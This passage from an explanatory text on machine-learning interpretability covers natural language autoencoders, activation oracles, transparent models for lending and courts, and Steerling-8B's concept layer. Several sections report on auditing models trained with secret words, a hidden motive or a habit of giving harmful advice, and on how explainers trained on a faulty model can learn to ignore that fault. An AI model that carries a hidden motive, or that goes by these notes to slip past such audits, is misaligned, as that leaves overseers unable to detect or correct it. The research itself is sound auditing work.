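If the score doesn't reward truth, a developer can add a separate reward for it. Bazzani and Mossing did this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) for an NLA that explains Qwen3-8B. A Claude model compared the NLA's descriptions with the text and with several possible continuations, and graded them from 1 to 9. The grades made up about half of the reward.

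With the extra reward applied throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. For an announcement about a university's Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the extra reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement", which was safer but much less useful. Bazzani and Mossing had more success when they trained for 500 steps without the reward and then added it for a final 50. This made the claims substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

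They also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, and a summary of the activations for earlier tokens. The improved NLA did better on most of their tests. All the test results improved over the first 100 steps of training, but after that the NLA became worse at identifying when a book was written and at naming the method behind the model's answer to a mathematics problem, even though its reconstruction score kept rising. A developer who chose the version with the highest score would therefore get a worse tool for these two tasks.

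In one test, they checked whether an NLA can reveal information that a model holds but can't report. Qwen3-8B predicted a writer's age group, native language or historical period, first from a text and then from the NLA's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations on that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question, so the activations evidently held information that the model could not use when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, given the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either the text or the descriptions. An auditor with access to a stronger model should therefore try giving it the text first.

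The results were less encouraging for questions about why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a mark beside one option, which was the right answer 30 times and then a wrong one. They asked whether the NLA's descriptions could reveal which of the model's mistakes the mark had caused. None of their improvements helped, and neither did training beyond the first 100 steps. They cite a study by Karvonen and others from earlier in 2026 that tested several explainers that read activations, including NLAs. These were no more useful than the conversation alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

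An applicant who asks why a lender refused her wants to know which details of her application led to the refusal. On present evidence, an NLA is better at suggesting what information a model represents than at showing which of that information affected its decision. A lender that uses a language model would therefore still have to test directly how changes to her application affect the result.

### Moving the explainer to another model

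Unlike LIME, an NLA is made from one model and usually reads one of its layers. A lender that switched to a different family of models would have to train a new NLA. For Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 processors. Using an NLA also takes a lot of computation, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating about five million tokens.

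Reusing an NLA on a fine-tuned version of the same model is more practical. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* on models with secret words, using 20 lightly fine-tuned copies of each of four originals. The table shows the average change in the NLA's score from each original to its copies.

| Original model | On prompts about the secret | On neutral prompts |
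|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | −0.31 | −0.08 |

Three of the four NLAs worked about as well on the copies as on the original. The Llama NLA lost the most on prompts about the secret, which are the ones an auditor would care about, although it had started from a higher score than the Qwen NLA. Heavier retraining made the original NLA unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly computer code. A developer can measure this loss before relying on an old NLA, but a good score on the new model doesn't show whether the descriptions are true.

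Blasi Núñez and colleagues also gave the NLAs the difference between a copy's activation and the original's, to find out what fine-tuning had changed. The NLAs named the secret word for most of the copies, sometimes from activations that came before the user's message. On a harder task, an AI agent used the output of different tools to work out how three models had learned to give harmful advice. Its average grade out of 5 was 2.67 with the NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with an older method that needs no training. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. The NLA's descriptions tended to focus on the format of the text and mention the harmful subject only briefly.

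Karvonen and colleagues' tests show that oracles work well on fine-tuned copies of the model they were trained on. However, they can miss habits that the original model had. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained oracles on models with an odd habit, such as a preference for Italian food. These oracles rarely reported that habit in any model, although they could still detect a different one, such as a fixation on submarines. An oracle trained on a model with neither habit detected both.

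They suggest that the first oracle learned to ignore the preference for Italian food because it was present in all the activations the oracle trained on, but none of the correct answers mentioned it. If they are right, a developer who trains a new oracle for each version of a model may teach each one to ignore whatever faults that version already has. Keeping an oracle trained before the fault appeared would avoid this, but some faults develop gradually or during a model's earliest training, and then no version without the fault exists.

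NLAs may suffer less from this problem. In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the NLA from the model that had the hidden motive, and its descriptions still sometimes mentioned the motive. The two experiments used different models and different faults, so they don't show whether NLAs are safer in general. A developer can test a particular explainer by training a known fault into a copy of the model, building the explainer from that copy, and checking whether it reports the fault.

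## Building a transparent model for tabular data and measuring its cost

A lender with tabular data can often avoid testing an explainer by training a model that people can read. It then needs to check whether that model predicts as well as an opaque one. On recent benchmarks, readable models are usually less accurate than opaque ones, though often by less than one would expect from the rankings.

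### The procedure

1. Choose a readable form with people who know the field. For insurance pricing, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, require an exact description of each factor's effect, few factors, and smooth curves. A lender might require that the estimated risk never falls as missed payments increase.
2. Fit a simple version first. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models or decision trees and moving to more flexible forms gradually, measuring the gain each time.
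3. Inspect the fitted model with the same experts and look for effects that make no sense.
4. Repair the data or the features.
5. Refit the model, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the experts find nothing more to correct.
6. Compare it with the best opaque model the lender can train, using records that neither model has seen.

Suppose the model in step 3 gives applicants with an income of $0 a lower risk than those who earn $20,000. A loan officer might realise this is because staff enter 0 for existing customers whose income is already on file. The lender can then fill in the missing incomes and refit the model.

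Rudin describes a project of this kind that predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets and accounting records of cables from as far back as the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. The team improved the predictions significantly by reading the models, correcting the data and dropping false assumptions about how the data arose.

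An opaque model can also learn from the repaired data, so the comparison in step 6 is fair only if both models are trained on it. In New York, the most accurate models the team found were still simple ones with meaningful features.

### The price of a rule

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first one that applies decides the case. Longer lists can fit the training data better but are harder to read. A developer can balance the two by looking for the list with the lowest value of

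error + λ × size

where error is the share of training cases the list gets wrong, size is its number of rules, and λ is the price of each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

| | Error | Score if λ = 0.01 | Score if λ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rules | 34% | 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 | 0.346 |
| Eight rules | 32% | 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40 | 0.336 |

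The shorter list scores better at the higher value of λ, the longer list scores better at the lower value, and the two tie when λ is 0.004. The lender can't calculate which value is right, so it should try several and show the experts the results.

Older methods add one condition at a time, choosing the best available at each step, and then prune. Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. When such a model performs badly, the developer can't tell whether rules don't suit the problem or the search missed a good set of rules.

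### Finding the best list without trying them all

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) introduced CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), which removes that doubt by proving that no other list has a better score. It can't do this by checking every list, because with 100 possible conditions, there are about 970,000 ways to choose and order three of them and about 7.5 quadrillion ways for eight.

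CORELS builds lists from the top, one rule at a time, and keeps track of the best score so far. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) explains that CORELS calculates a lower bound for each beginning, a score that no list starting that way can beat. If the bound is worse than the best score so far, CORELS discards every list with that beginning.

The bound is the share of all cases that the first rules misclassify, which later rules can't change, plus λ for each of those first rules. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.37, and two opening rules misclassify 36% of all cases. Their bound is 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38, so no list that begins with them can improve on 0.37. With 100 conditions, this calculation eliminates more than 900,000 five-rule lists.

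Other shortcuts follow from the same objective. At a λ of 0.01, a rule that applies to fewer than 1% of cases can't correct enough mistakes to offset the penalty for adding it. When several beginnings contain the same rules in different orders, CORELS keeps only the best order.

On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. The lists were as accurate as random forests on those datasets. But the proof covers only the training data and the candidate rules. If the developer supplies only an age limit of 25 and the risk changes at 23, CORELS can't find the better limit.

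### Three rules and COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example uses records from Broward County, Florida, where CORELS took under a minute to find this list:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
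4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS, the secret score central to the dispute over race, requires more than 130 factors by Rudin's count. On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. COMPAS gives a graded score and the list only a yes or no, so they aren't interchangeable.

A model with few inputs gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. At a 1% typing-error rate, about 73% of forms with 130 answers would contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with the list's three inputs (age, sex and prior offences). A defendant can also check all three inputs.

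A judge can also see what the list leaves out. Rudin says that COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current charge and that many judges may not know this. The list does not use it either, but a judge who has read the list knows to consider the charge separately. Objectionable rules are also easy to see. The first rule flags a 19-year-old man with no record but not a 19-year-old woman with no record, so a court can debate whether to use sex at all.

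### Scoring systems

Lenders and courts often want degrees of risk, which a scoring system can provide. It adds and subtracts whole-number points for a few facts. A lender's version might look like this:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value for everyone | −3 |
| Recent missed payment | +2 |
| Four or more bad accounts | +3 |
| Credit history longer than ten years | −1 |

The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts the total, t, into a probability. An applicant with a recent missed payment and a long credit history has a total of −2, which gives a 12% risk of default. If she also had four bad accounts, her total would be 1 and her risk 73%.

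Experts have written scoring systems by hand since at least 1928, when the criminologist Ernest Burgess scored people as more likely to violate parole for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A readable model can still contain such prejudices, though they are easy to see.

A developer could instead fit a logistic regression and round its weights, but rounding can discard useful information. Three weights of 0.4 all become zero, although an applicant with all three facts should receive 1.2 points. The RiskSLIM algorithm searches the whole numbers from −10 to 10 directly for the lowest value of

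average of log(1 + exp(−y × t)) + λ × number of facts used

where y is 1 for a borrower who defaulted and −1 for one who repaid. The first term is large when the model is confident and wrong. Ten facts allow about 17 trillion combinations of points, but Rudin reports that RiskSLIM can find the best or nearly the best within minutes for a moderate number of facts. One of her collaborators had spent months on the same task by hand.

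### Additive models

Points treat every applicant with a missed payment alike, whether she missed one or ten. An additive model replaces each fact's points with a curve. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, write it as

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

where β₀ is a starting value, D is the number of features, and each f_i is a shape function that turns one feature into a contribution. A lender can plot the contribution of debt and see, for instance, that it stays flat up to $10,000 and then climbs. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum becomes a probability by the same formula as the points. Scoring systems are a special case of linear models, which are a special case of additive models, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) sets out, so a developer can move from one to the next when the gain in accuracy justifies it.

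The basic form can't represent the effect of two features that matter only in combination, as in the earlier example x₁·x₂. Developers can add a term for a pair of features and plot it as a heatmap. Twenty features form 190 pairs, so a method called FAST fits the single features first, then repeatedly adds the pair that most reduces the remaining error.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from many small decision trees, which can capture sudden jumps that smoother curves miss. Neural additive models use a small neural network for each curve. The plot of each curve shows everything its network contributes to the prediction, so nobody needs to follow the calculations inside the network.

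### When a readable form stops being readable

A decision tree with 300 leaves has the same form as one with six, but it is readable for only some questions. The lender can still show an applicant the path that led to her refusal, although at least one path in the tree must have nine or more conditions. A regulator who wants to know how the tree treats young applicants would have to compare hundreds of leaves.

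Zschech and colleagues collected definitions that include Lipton's distinction between a model that a person can understand as a whole and one whose separate parts make sense. The large tree is understandable only in the second sense. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, which is a reasonable warning but not a strict limit, since people can also write things down.

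An additive model can mislead even when it has only a few charts. Zhang and colleagues give the example

f = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

Both single-feature charts slope downwards, so someone who reads them and skips the heatmap will conclude that raising x₁ lowers the output. But raising x₁ by 1 increases the output by 0.9 as long as x₁ remains the smaller of the two features, because the pair's term rises by 1.

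Correlated features cause a different problem. If two columns are identical, the developer can move an effect from one chart to the other without changing any prediction. Zhang and colleagues fitted neural additive models to two different sets of three features from the same artificial data. The typical errors were almost equal (0.528 and 0.539), but the charts attributed part of the outcome to different features. Each set of charts correctly describes its own model, so an applicant would still learn how that model scored her, but a researcher who took either set to show what causes default could be wrong.

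Models with more than two possible outcomes are harder to read, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that this is a challenge even for relatively simple additive models. If the outcomes are "repays", "pays late" and "defaults", a feature can raise the score for "defaults" and still lower the probability of default, because it raises the score for "pays late" even more.

The lender can test readability by giving staff the model and some new cases, and asking them to work out the predictions and say what would happen if one fact changed. If they can't, the model isn't transparent to them, whatever its form.

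### Why accurate simple models might exist

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be less readable to be more accurate. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features that analysts have prepared carefully. She criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the American military research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, because the chart has no scales and no data behind it. She also argues that researchers exaggerate the differences between algorithms by tuning their own methods thoroughly and the simple ones poorly.

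In a 2018 competition, FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that transparent models performed as well as explained black boxes on the competition data. *General Pitfalls* cites an older finding by David Hand that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection of datasets, though whether the remaining difference matters depends on the decision being made.

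Rudin proposes an explanation for such results based on the Rashomon set, the set of nearly best models. A finite dataset often allows many models of similar accuracy, which would explain why random forests, neural networks and other methods often perform similarly although they work differently. If the set is large and its members make varied predictions, it probably includes some that a simpler function could approximate well, and that function would then be accurate enough to belong to the set too.

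The argument shows only what is probable, so for a particular dataset, a large set could still consist entirely of complicated models. Researchers can check this for rule lists using the method in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022), which extends CORELS to find every list that scores close to the best one. But a list can score close to the best rule list and still far below the best opaque model, so the developer also has to compare it with the opaque model.

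If several good lists exist, experts can choose one that, for instance, doesn't use sex. Critics object that small changes in the data can produce a completely different tree or list. Rudin sees this as an advantage because it suggests that experts have many good models to choose from. The lender still needs to choose one and keep it, or applicants will receive different reasons after each refit.

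### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Readable models now compete with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. The lender gives such a model past records and a new applicant's details, and it makes a prediction without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes these models as opaque, although it finds some interpretable structure inside them.

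TabArena is a benchmark that ranks methods on 51 datasets by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. As *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on one foundation model, explains, a lead of 400 points means that a method should win ten times for every loss. The report also defines improvability, which is how much lower the best method's error is than the given method's, averaged over the datasets. These results from autumn 2026 come from Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*:

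| Method | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |
| EBM (additive model) | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 1,626 | 11.7% |
| Mitra-v2 (foundation model) | 1,761 | 8.4% |

The first four are tuned and combine several versions of the same method, which makes them harder to read. A single tuned EBM scored 1,220. The foundation models ran with their default settings.

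A lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets and TabPFN-3 should beat the EBM on about 89%. The differences in error are smaller than these win rates suggest. On a dataset where each method had its average improvability, the EBM's error would be about 4% higher than LightGBM's and 11% higher than TabPFN-3's. For an error of 20%, those gaps would be roughly one and two percentage points, respectively.

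The gap is wider on the 13 datasets where the task is to predict a number. There the EBM scored 1,150, LightGBM 1,515 and the leading foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, 2,395. In the original benchmark, *TabArena* (2025), the EBM also trailed boosted trees overall, with 1,292 against LightGBM's 1,532. Elo scores depend on which methods are compared, so the narrower overall gap in 2026 doesn't show that EBMs have improved.

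For a lender, the most relevant comparison is *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), which tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. Its main measure was AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Defaulters the model flagged | Flagged borrowers who defaulted |
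|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 67% | 46% |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 66% | 44% |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 65% | 38% |

All three models flagged about two-thirds of the defaulters, but logistic regression raised more false alarms. On these averages, for every 1,000 borrowers each model flagged, logistic regression included about 84 more who would have repaid than TabPFN-3 did. If the lender refuses everyone the model flags, applicants bear part of the harm from a less accurate model. This complicates Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions need readable models, because a wrongful refusal harms the applicant even when the reason for it is clear.

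Yet these figures probably overstate what the lender would lose. Baesens and colleagues didn't test an additive model, which can follow curves that an ordinary logistic regression misses. For tables with more than 99 features, they also replaced the features with mathematical combinations of them, which would make even logistic regression hard to read.

Logistic regression predicted the overall number of defaults more accurately than TabPFN-3. Averaged over the datasets, its mean prediction was within 0.08 percentage points of the true default rate. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 points, which is equivalent to 142 unexpected defaults in a portfolio of 10,000 loans. A lender can correct this by using its own records to recalibrate the model's outputs.

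One of their experiments bears on the Rashomon argument, by which simple models should do relatively well when the data contain little information. In six datasets, they removed defaulters until the default rate fell from 15% to 0.25%. The AUC of CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, fell from 0.770 to 0.683, while logistic regression's fell only from 0.716 to 0.689, leaving it slightly ahead. But TabPFN-3 still scored 0.718. It is a foundation model that uses patterns learned in earlier training, so a shortage of local data may no longer bring simple models level with the best opaque ones.

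Other studies are more favourable to readable models. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, draw on newer additive models to question the assumption that black boxes predict better. Laub and colleagues report that their neural additive model outperformed other methods in most of their comparisons on insurance data. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls EBMs competitive with random forests and boosted trees on several standard datasets, but its baseline figures come from the documentation for the EBM software.

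Benchmarks like these use fixed datasets, so they leave out the inspection and repair that much of Rudin's case depends on. They can't measure how much a lender would gain by correcting its records. But they suggest that the lender shouldn't assume the two kinds of model are equally accurate, especially if it has never tried a foundation model.

### Computation, expertise and trade secrets

Finding the best rule list or scoring system is computationally hard in the worst case, so CORELS and RiskSLIM may not scale to very large tables. Additive models are easier to fit. In the 2025 TabArena results, training and tuning an EBM took about 1,330 seconds per thousand rows, compared with 420 for LightGBM and 1,660 for CatBoost. The EBM made predictions faster than either.

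Expertise may cost more than computing time. Someone has to decide what counts as readable for the task, construct meaningful features and investigate strange results. Rudin admits that many organisations have no analysts with the right training, but argues that analysts' time is cheaper than a flawed model when the stakes are high. This is plausible for a bank that makes a million decisions a year with one model, but less so for a small charity that makes fifty.

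A company that sells predictions also couldn't charge a licence fee for the three-rule list, because anyone can copy it from this page. Rudin objects that the companies that profit from secret models don't suffer when the models are wrong. A defendant, for example, may spend extra years in prison because of an error in a score.

Some owners say they keep their models secret so that people can't game them. Rudin replies that a well-designed model rewards real improvement, so an applicant who raises her credit score should also become more likely to repay. This is true of paying off debt, but not of features that are only signs of reliability, such as the savings account that refused applicants opened because the lender told them to. A lender that publishes its model would have to find and remove such features, which might make the model less accurate.

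### Two proposals for regulators

Rudin's first proposal would bar organisations from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in such a case could count as false advertising. A public body or foundation could replace the lost licence fees by paying developers a lump sum, and release the model to everyone. She accepts that the rule could drive companies away from useful work if regulators applied it too broadly.

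The proposal depends on what "equally well" means. It would have ruled out black boxes on FICO's competition data, if Rudin's account is right. On the 14 sets of loan records, a lender could cite the gap between 0.764 and 0.715 to justify keeping its foundation model, unless someone found a better readable model. A regulator would have to decide in advance how large a gap to allow and who must search for the readable model. Rudin assigns the search to the seller, which has the data but also a financial interest in not finding one.

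Her second proposal would only require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Customers and regulators could then judge whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of transparency, and the organisation would have to try the readable methods at least once.

A company could satisfy this rule with a badly tuned decision tree, the same trick Rudin accuses researchers of using. The regulator could prevent this by naming the methods to include, such as an EBM and an optimal rule list, and by letting an independent analyst repeat the comparison on the company's data. The second proposal is easier to defend than the first because it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for transparency, and it would produce the evidence needed to make that decision for each use.

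## Building explanations into a neural network

Rule lists and additive models work on tables whose columns a person can interpret. Text and images have no such columns, so a lender that wants to use applicants' letters or bank statements will probably need a neural network. Some researchers try to build explanations into the network, usually by adding a concept bottleneck.

### Named concepts between input and output

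Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. These split a prediction into two steps:

x → c → y

A network turns the input x into scores c for concepts that people have named, and a simpler function turns the scores into the output y. In the original version, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain, the second step is a weighted sum. Suppose the lender's network processes an applicant's bank statements and scores three concepts from 0 to 1:

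| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable income | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Heavy existing debt | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Long record of repayment | 0.9 | −2 | −1.8 |

With a starting value of −1, the total is 0.3. The formula used for scoring systems converts this to a 57% risk of default. A loan officer who knows that the applicant is a teacher paid only in term time might lower "unstable income" to 0.1. The total then falls by 1.4 to −1.1, and the risk to 25%. An ordinary network has no number that the officer could correct in this way.

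Training such a model requires a record of who repaid and someone to label the bank statements for each concept. The labels let training penalise wrong concept scores as well as wrong predictions.

The step from x to c usually remains opaque. The network might score "unstable income" from irregular deposits or from the applicant's address, and the table would look the same. Training can encourage it to use the address. If applicants from one district default more often, the network can predict better by raising their "unstable income" score by 0.2, which adds 0.4 to their totals. The arithmetic is still correct, and lowering the score still changes the total by the amount the weight implies, but the score now partly reflects where the applicant lives, a problem called concept leakage.

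Koh and colleagues address this by training the two steps separately. The first network then learns only from the concept labels, so training doesn't reward it for passing on other information. But the model can't use anything the list of concepts leaves out. Later designs add unnamed concepts to carry the missing information, which improves the predictions but makes the explanation less complete.

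### Attention weights and the words that mattered

Attention is the best-known case of a readable part of a network that people mistook for an explanation of the whole. In early attention networks, a recurrent network processed a sentence word by word and produced a list of numbers at each word. The next layer gave each list a weight and passed on the weighted sum. Because a weighted sum is easy to follow, researchers displayed the weights as a measure of how important each word was.

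The attention weights in such a network correctly describe how it combined the lists, but each list no longer stands for a single word. Suppose the network processes "She did not repay the loan" and gives "repay" 90% of the attention and "not" 1%. The recurrent network has already processed "not" when it reaches "repay", so the list at "repay" represents both words. Deleting "not" could reverse the prediction, even though a reader would conclude from the weights that it hardly mattered.

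*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author as the paper on scaling, uses this history as a warning. It cites Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and others who found that attention weights often don't faithfully explain a prediction. In some networks the weights may still match the words' importance, but a developer has to test that in each network.

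Madsen and colleagues find the same weakness in neural modular networks, which answer a question by assembling a short program. To find the largest number in a passage, the program might be "find, then filter, then take the maximum". Anyone can read the program, but each step is a separate neural network that may not do what its name suggests. They conclude that many supposedly interpretable networks are only partly interpretable, because the designer has constrained one part and left opaque components elsewhere.

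### Training a model so that its explanations can be checked

Madsen and colleagues see few successes among post-hoc explainers either, so they describe three alternatives. All three change how developers train a model instead of restricting its structure.

One way to build explanations into a neural network is to train the model to suit its explainer. In early attempts such as L2X and INVASE, a selector chose which input features the predictor would see, but it learned to encode the answer in its choice of features. A newer version replaces the selector with an algorithm that removes unneeded features, while the model learns to predict from those that remain.

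Another approach is to train the model so that anyone can measure whether an explanation is faithful. Tests that delete the highlighted words, such as comprehensiveness, are unreliable for an ordinary model, which has rarely seen text with gaps and may react to the gaps themselves. Hiding random words during training makes gaps a normal input, so such tests become fair. The developer can then search for the list of words with the best test score. Researchers have done this with the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2 without changing their structure. The search is the difficult part, because a 20-word sentence has about a million possible lists.

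The last approach is to have the model explain itself in words, as chatbots already do. Madsen and colleagues call this potentially dangerous, and they know of no method that makes such explanations faithful. The people who write the training examples can't see how the model works, so training teaches it to give convincing explanations, whether or not they are true.

The second route is the most useful to a reviewer because it provides a test the reviewer can run. Steerling-8B, the largest attempt so far at a language model with built-in explanations, also relies on this route.

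### Steerling-8B and the missing interface

Steerling-8B is an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, a company whose business is interpretable models. Guide Labs released the weights in February 2026 and the full technical paper in August. In between, *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced an invitation-only platform built on the model. The company therefore benefits if people believe its results, although publishing the weights lets others test the model.

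Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue that ordinary training leaves a post-hoc explainer with no valid interface to the model. They use "interface" to mean quantities inside the model that have settled meanings, that the model uses for its predictions, and that someone can change with predictable results. Post-hoc explainers are designed to recover such quantities on the assumption that they exist, but ordinary training rewards correct predictions, not the development of these quantities.

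A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a model's activations. It can mislead them because it might detect information, such as an applicant's sex, that the model never uses. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, can find different features in the same model when developers retrain them with a new random seed.

Madsen and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if it predicts, within a stated margin, what happens when someone changes the input or an internal quantity. They also require that training prepared the model for that kind of change.

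They show that ordinary training doesn't guarantee faithful explanations, but they accept that each post-hoc method could succeed in principle. Their argument also matters less for a lender using tabular data. An application with $5,000 less debt is a normal input, so the lender can test a counterfactual without specially training the model. The argument is stronger for text, where removing a word often produces an input the model has rarely seen.

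### Labelling a trillion tokens

A concept layer needs labelled examples, and people could not label the 1.35 trillion tokens that Guide Labs used for training. The company built a system called Atlas to do it:

1. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages.
2. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. A language model named each group. This step produced most of the final list of 33,732 concepts, which also includes some for tone and other attributes.
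3. A smaller model learned to apply the concepts and labelled about 11 billion passages.

Atlas's names for concepts are as good as those people would choose. In a blind test, eight people rated how well names fitted the words most typical of a concept. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people averaged 3.50, though the test covered only 34 concepts. It is less certain that every concept should have a name. When people saw only the typical words, 55% of their responses described a recognisable idea, and 17% described the words as incoherent or noisy.

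The labels are also imperfect. Another language model rated how strongly each concept was present in the passage to which the labelling model had assigned it. The average rating was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means moderately present. Steerling-8B learned its concepts from labels that opaque models produced, and people have checked only a small sample of those labels.

### The concept layer

Most of Steerling-8B is a transformer, the standard network behind language models. It turns the text into an activation, h, from which an ordinary model would calculate a score for every possible output token. Steerling-8B first divides the activation into three parts:

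h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the named concepts, each multiplied by its score, u is the same sum for the unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. Every output score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it divides into the same three parts.

Real activations in this model have 4,096 numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let h be (4, 1), and let the weights for the word "loan" be (2, 1). The score for "loan" is then 4 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9.

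| Part | Share of the activation | Contribution to "loan" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concept "consumer credit", scored 0.9 | 0.9 × (3, 0) = (2.7, 0) | 5.4 |
| An unnamed concept, scored 0.5 | 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1) | 2.0 |
| Leftover | (0.8, 0) | 1.6 |
| Total | (4, 1) | 9.0 |

In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token, so a person can read the whole list.

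The split is exact, but that doesn't show that the concepts are right. If the layer had wrongly given "medieval music" a score of 0.9, the leftover would have changed to compensate, and the parts would still have added up to 9. Whether the concepts mean anything depends on the training.

Guide Labs therefore adds several penalties to the usual one for bad predictions. The most important compares the concept scores with Atlas's labels. A label records only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, so the model calculates the chance that it appears at least once:

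1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's scores at each of the passage's hidden tokens. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 78%. Other penalties push the unnamed concepts to cover what the named ones miss, without repeating them. Training also removes random parts of the leftover, so that the model learns not to depend on it.

The model learns by filling in hidden tokens, working on blocks of 64 tokens, instead of always predicting the next one, so it has processed hidden tokens throughout its training. To estimate how much a word in the prompt mattered, Guide Labs compares it with a hidden token, much as in the second route above.

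### What passes through unnamed concepts

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the contributions to the model's outputs, or 89.3% after further training to follow instructions. The leftover accounts for the rest. These figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so they don't show how much of a typical prediction comes from concepts whose names people could have known in advance. The model has 101,196 unnamed concepts, three times as many as named ones. During the instruction training, a measure of the overlap between the two groups, ideally zero, rose from 1.5 to 2.9.

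Guide Labs can name these unnamed concepts afterwards by listing the tokens that each one promotes most strongly and looking for a theme. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding concepts for British spellings, for "you" in six languages and for broken text encoding. This is a post-hoc explanation, but it has an advantage over most because the model does use the quantity being explained. On a measure of concept coherence, the unnamed concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30, and the named ones between 0.35 and 0.45.

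Even the named concepts cover only the end of the calculation. The concept layer contains 4% of the parameters, and nearly all the rest turn text into the activation. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim people can understand the entire model.

*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the release of the same name, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the last step, because their contributions are part of the score. But the transformer may already have determined the word by then, and the concept layer may only describe the result.

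Most of Atlas's concepts are topics of text, so the model could correctly attribute a refusal letter to "consumer credit" and a formal tone. The refused applicant would learn what the letter was about, but not which detail of her application led to the refusal. A lender could instead train the model on concepts such as "unstable income", but it would need labels for them.

### What the concept layer costs

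The concept layer has to be large enough to hold the whole list of concepts, so it makes up most of a small model, about 89% at 10 million parameters. Madsen and colleagues calculate that with a fixed list, the layer's share would fall below 1% at the size of today's largest models. But they also hope to expand the list to millions of concepts, which would increase that share again.

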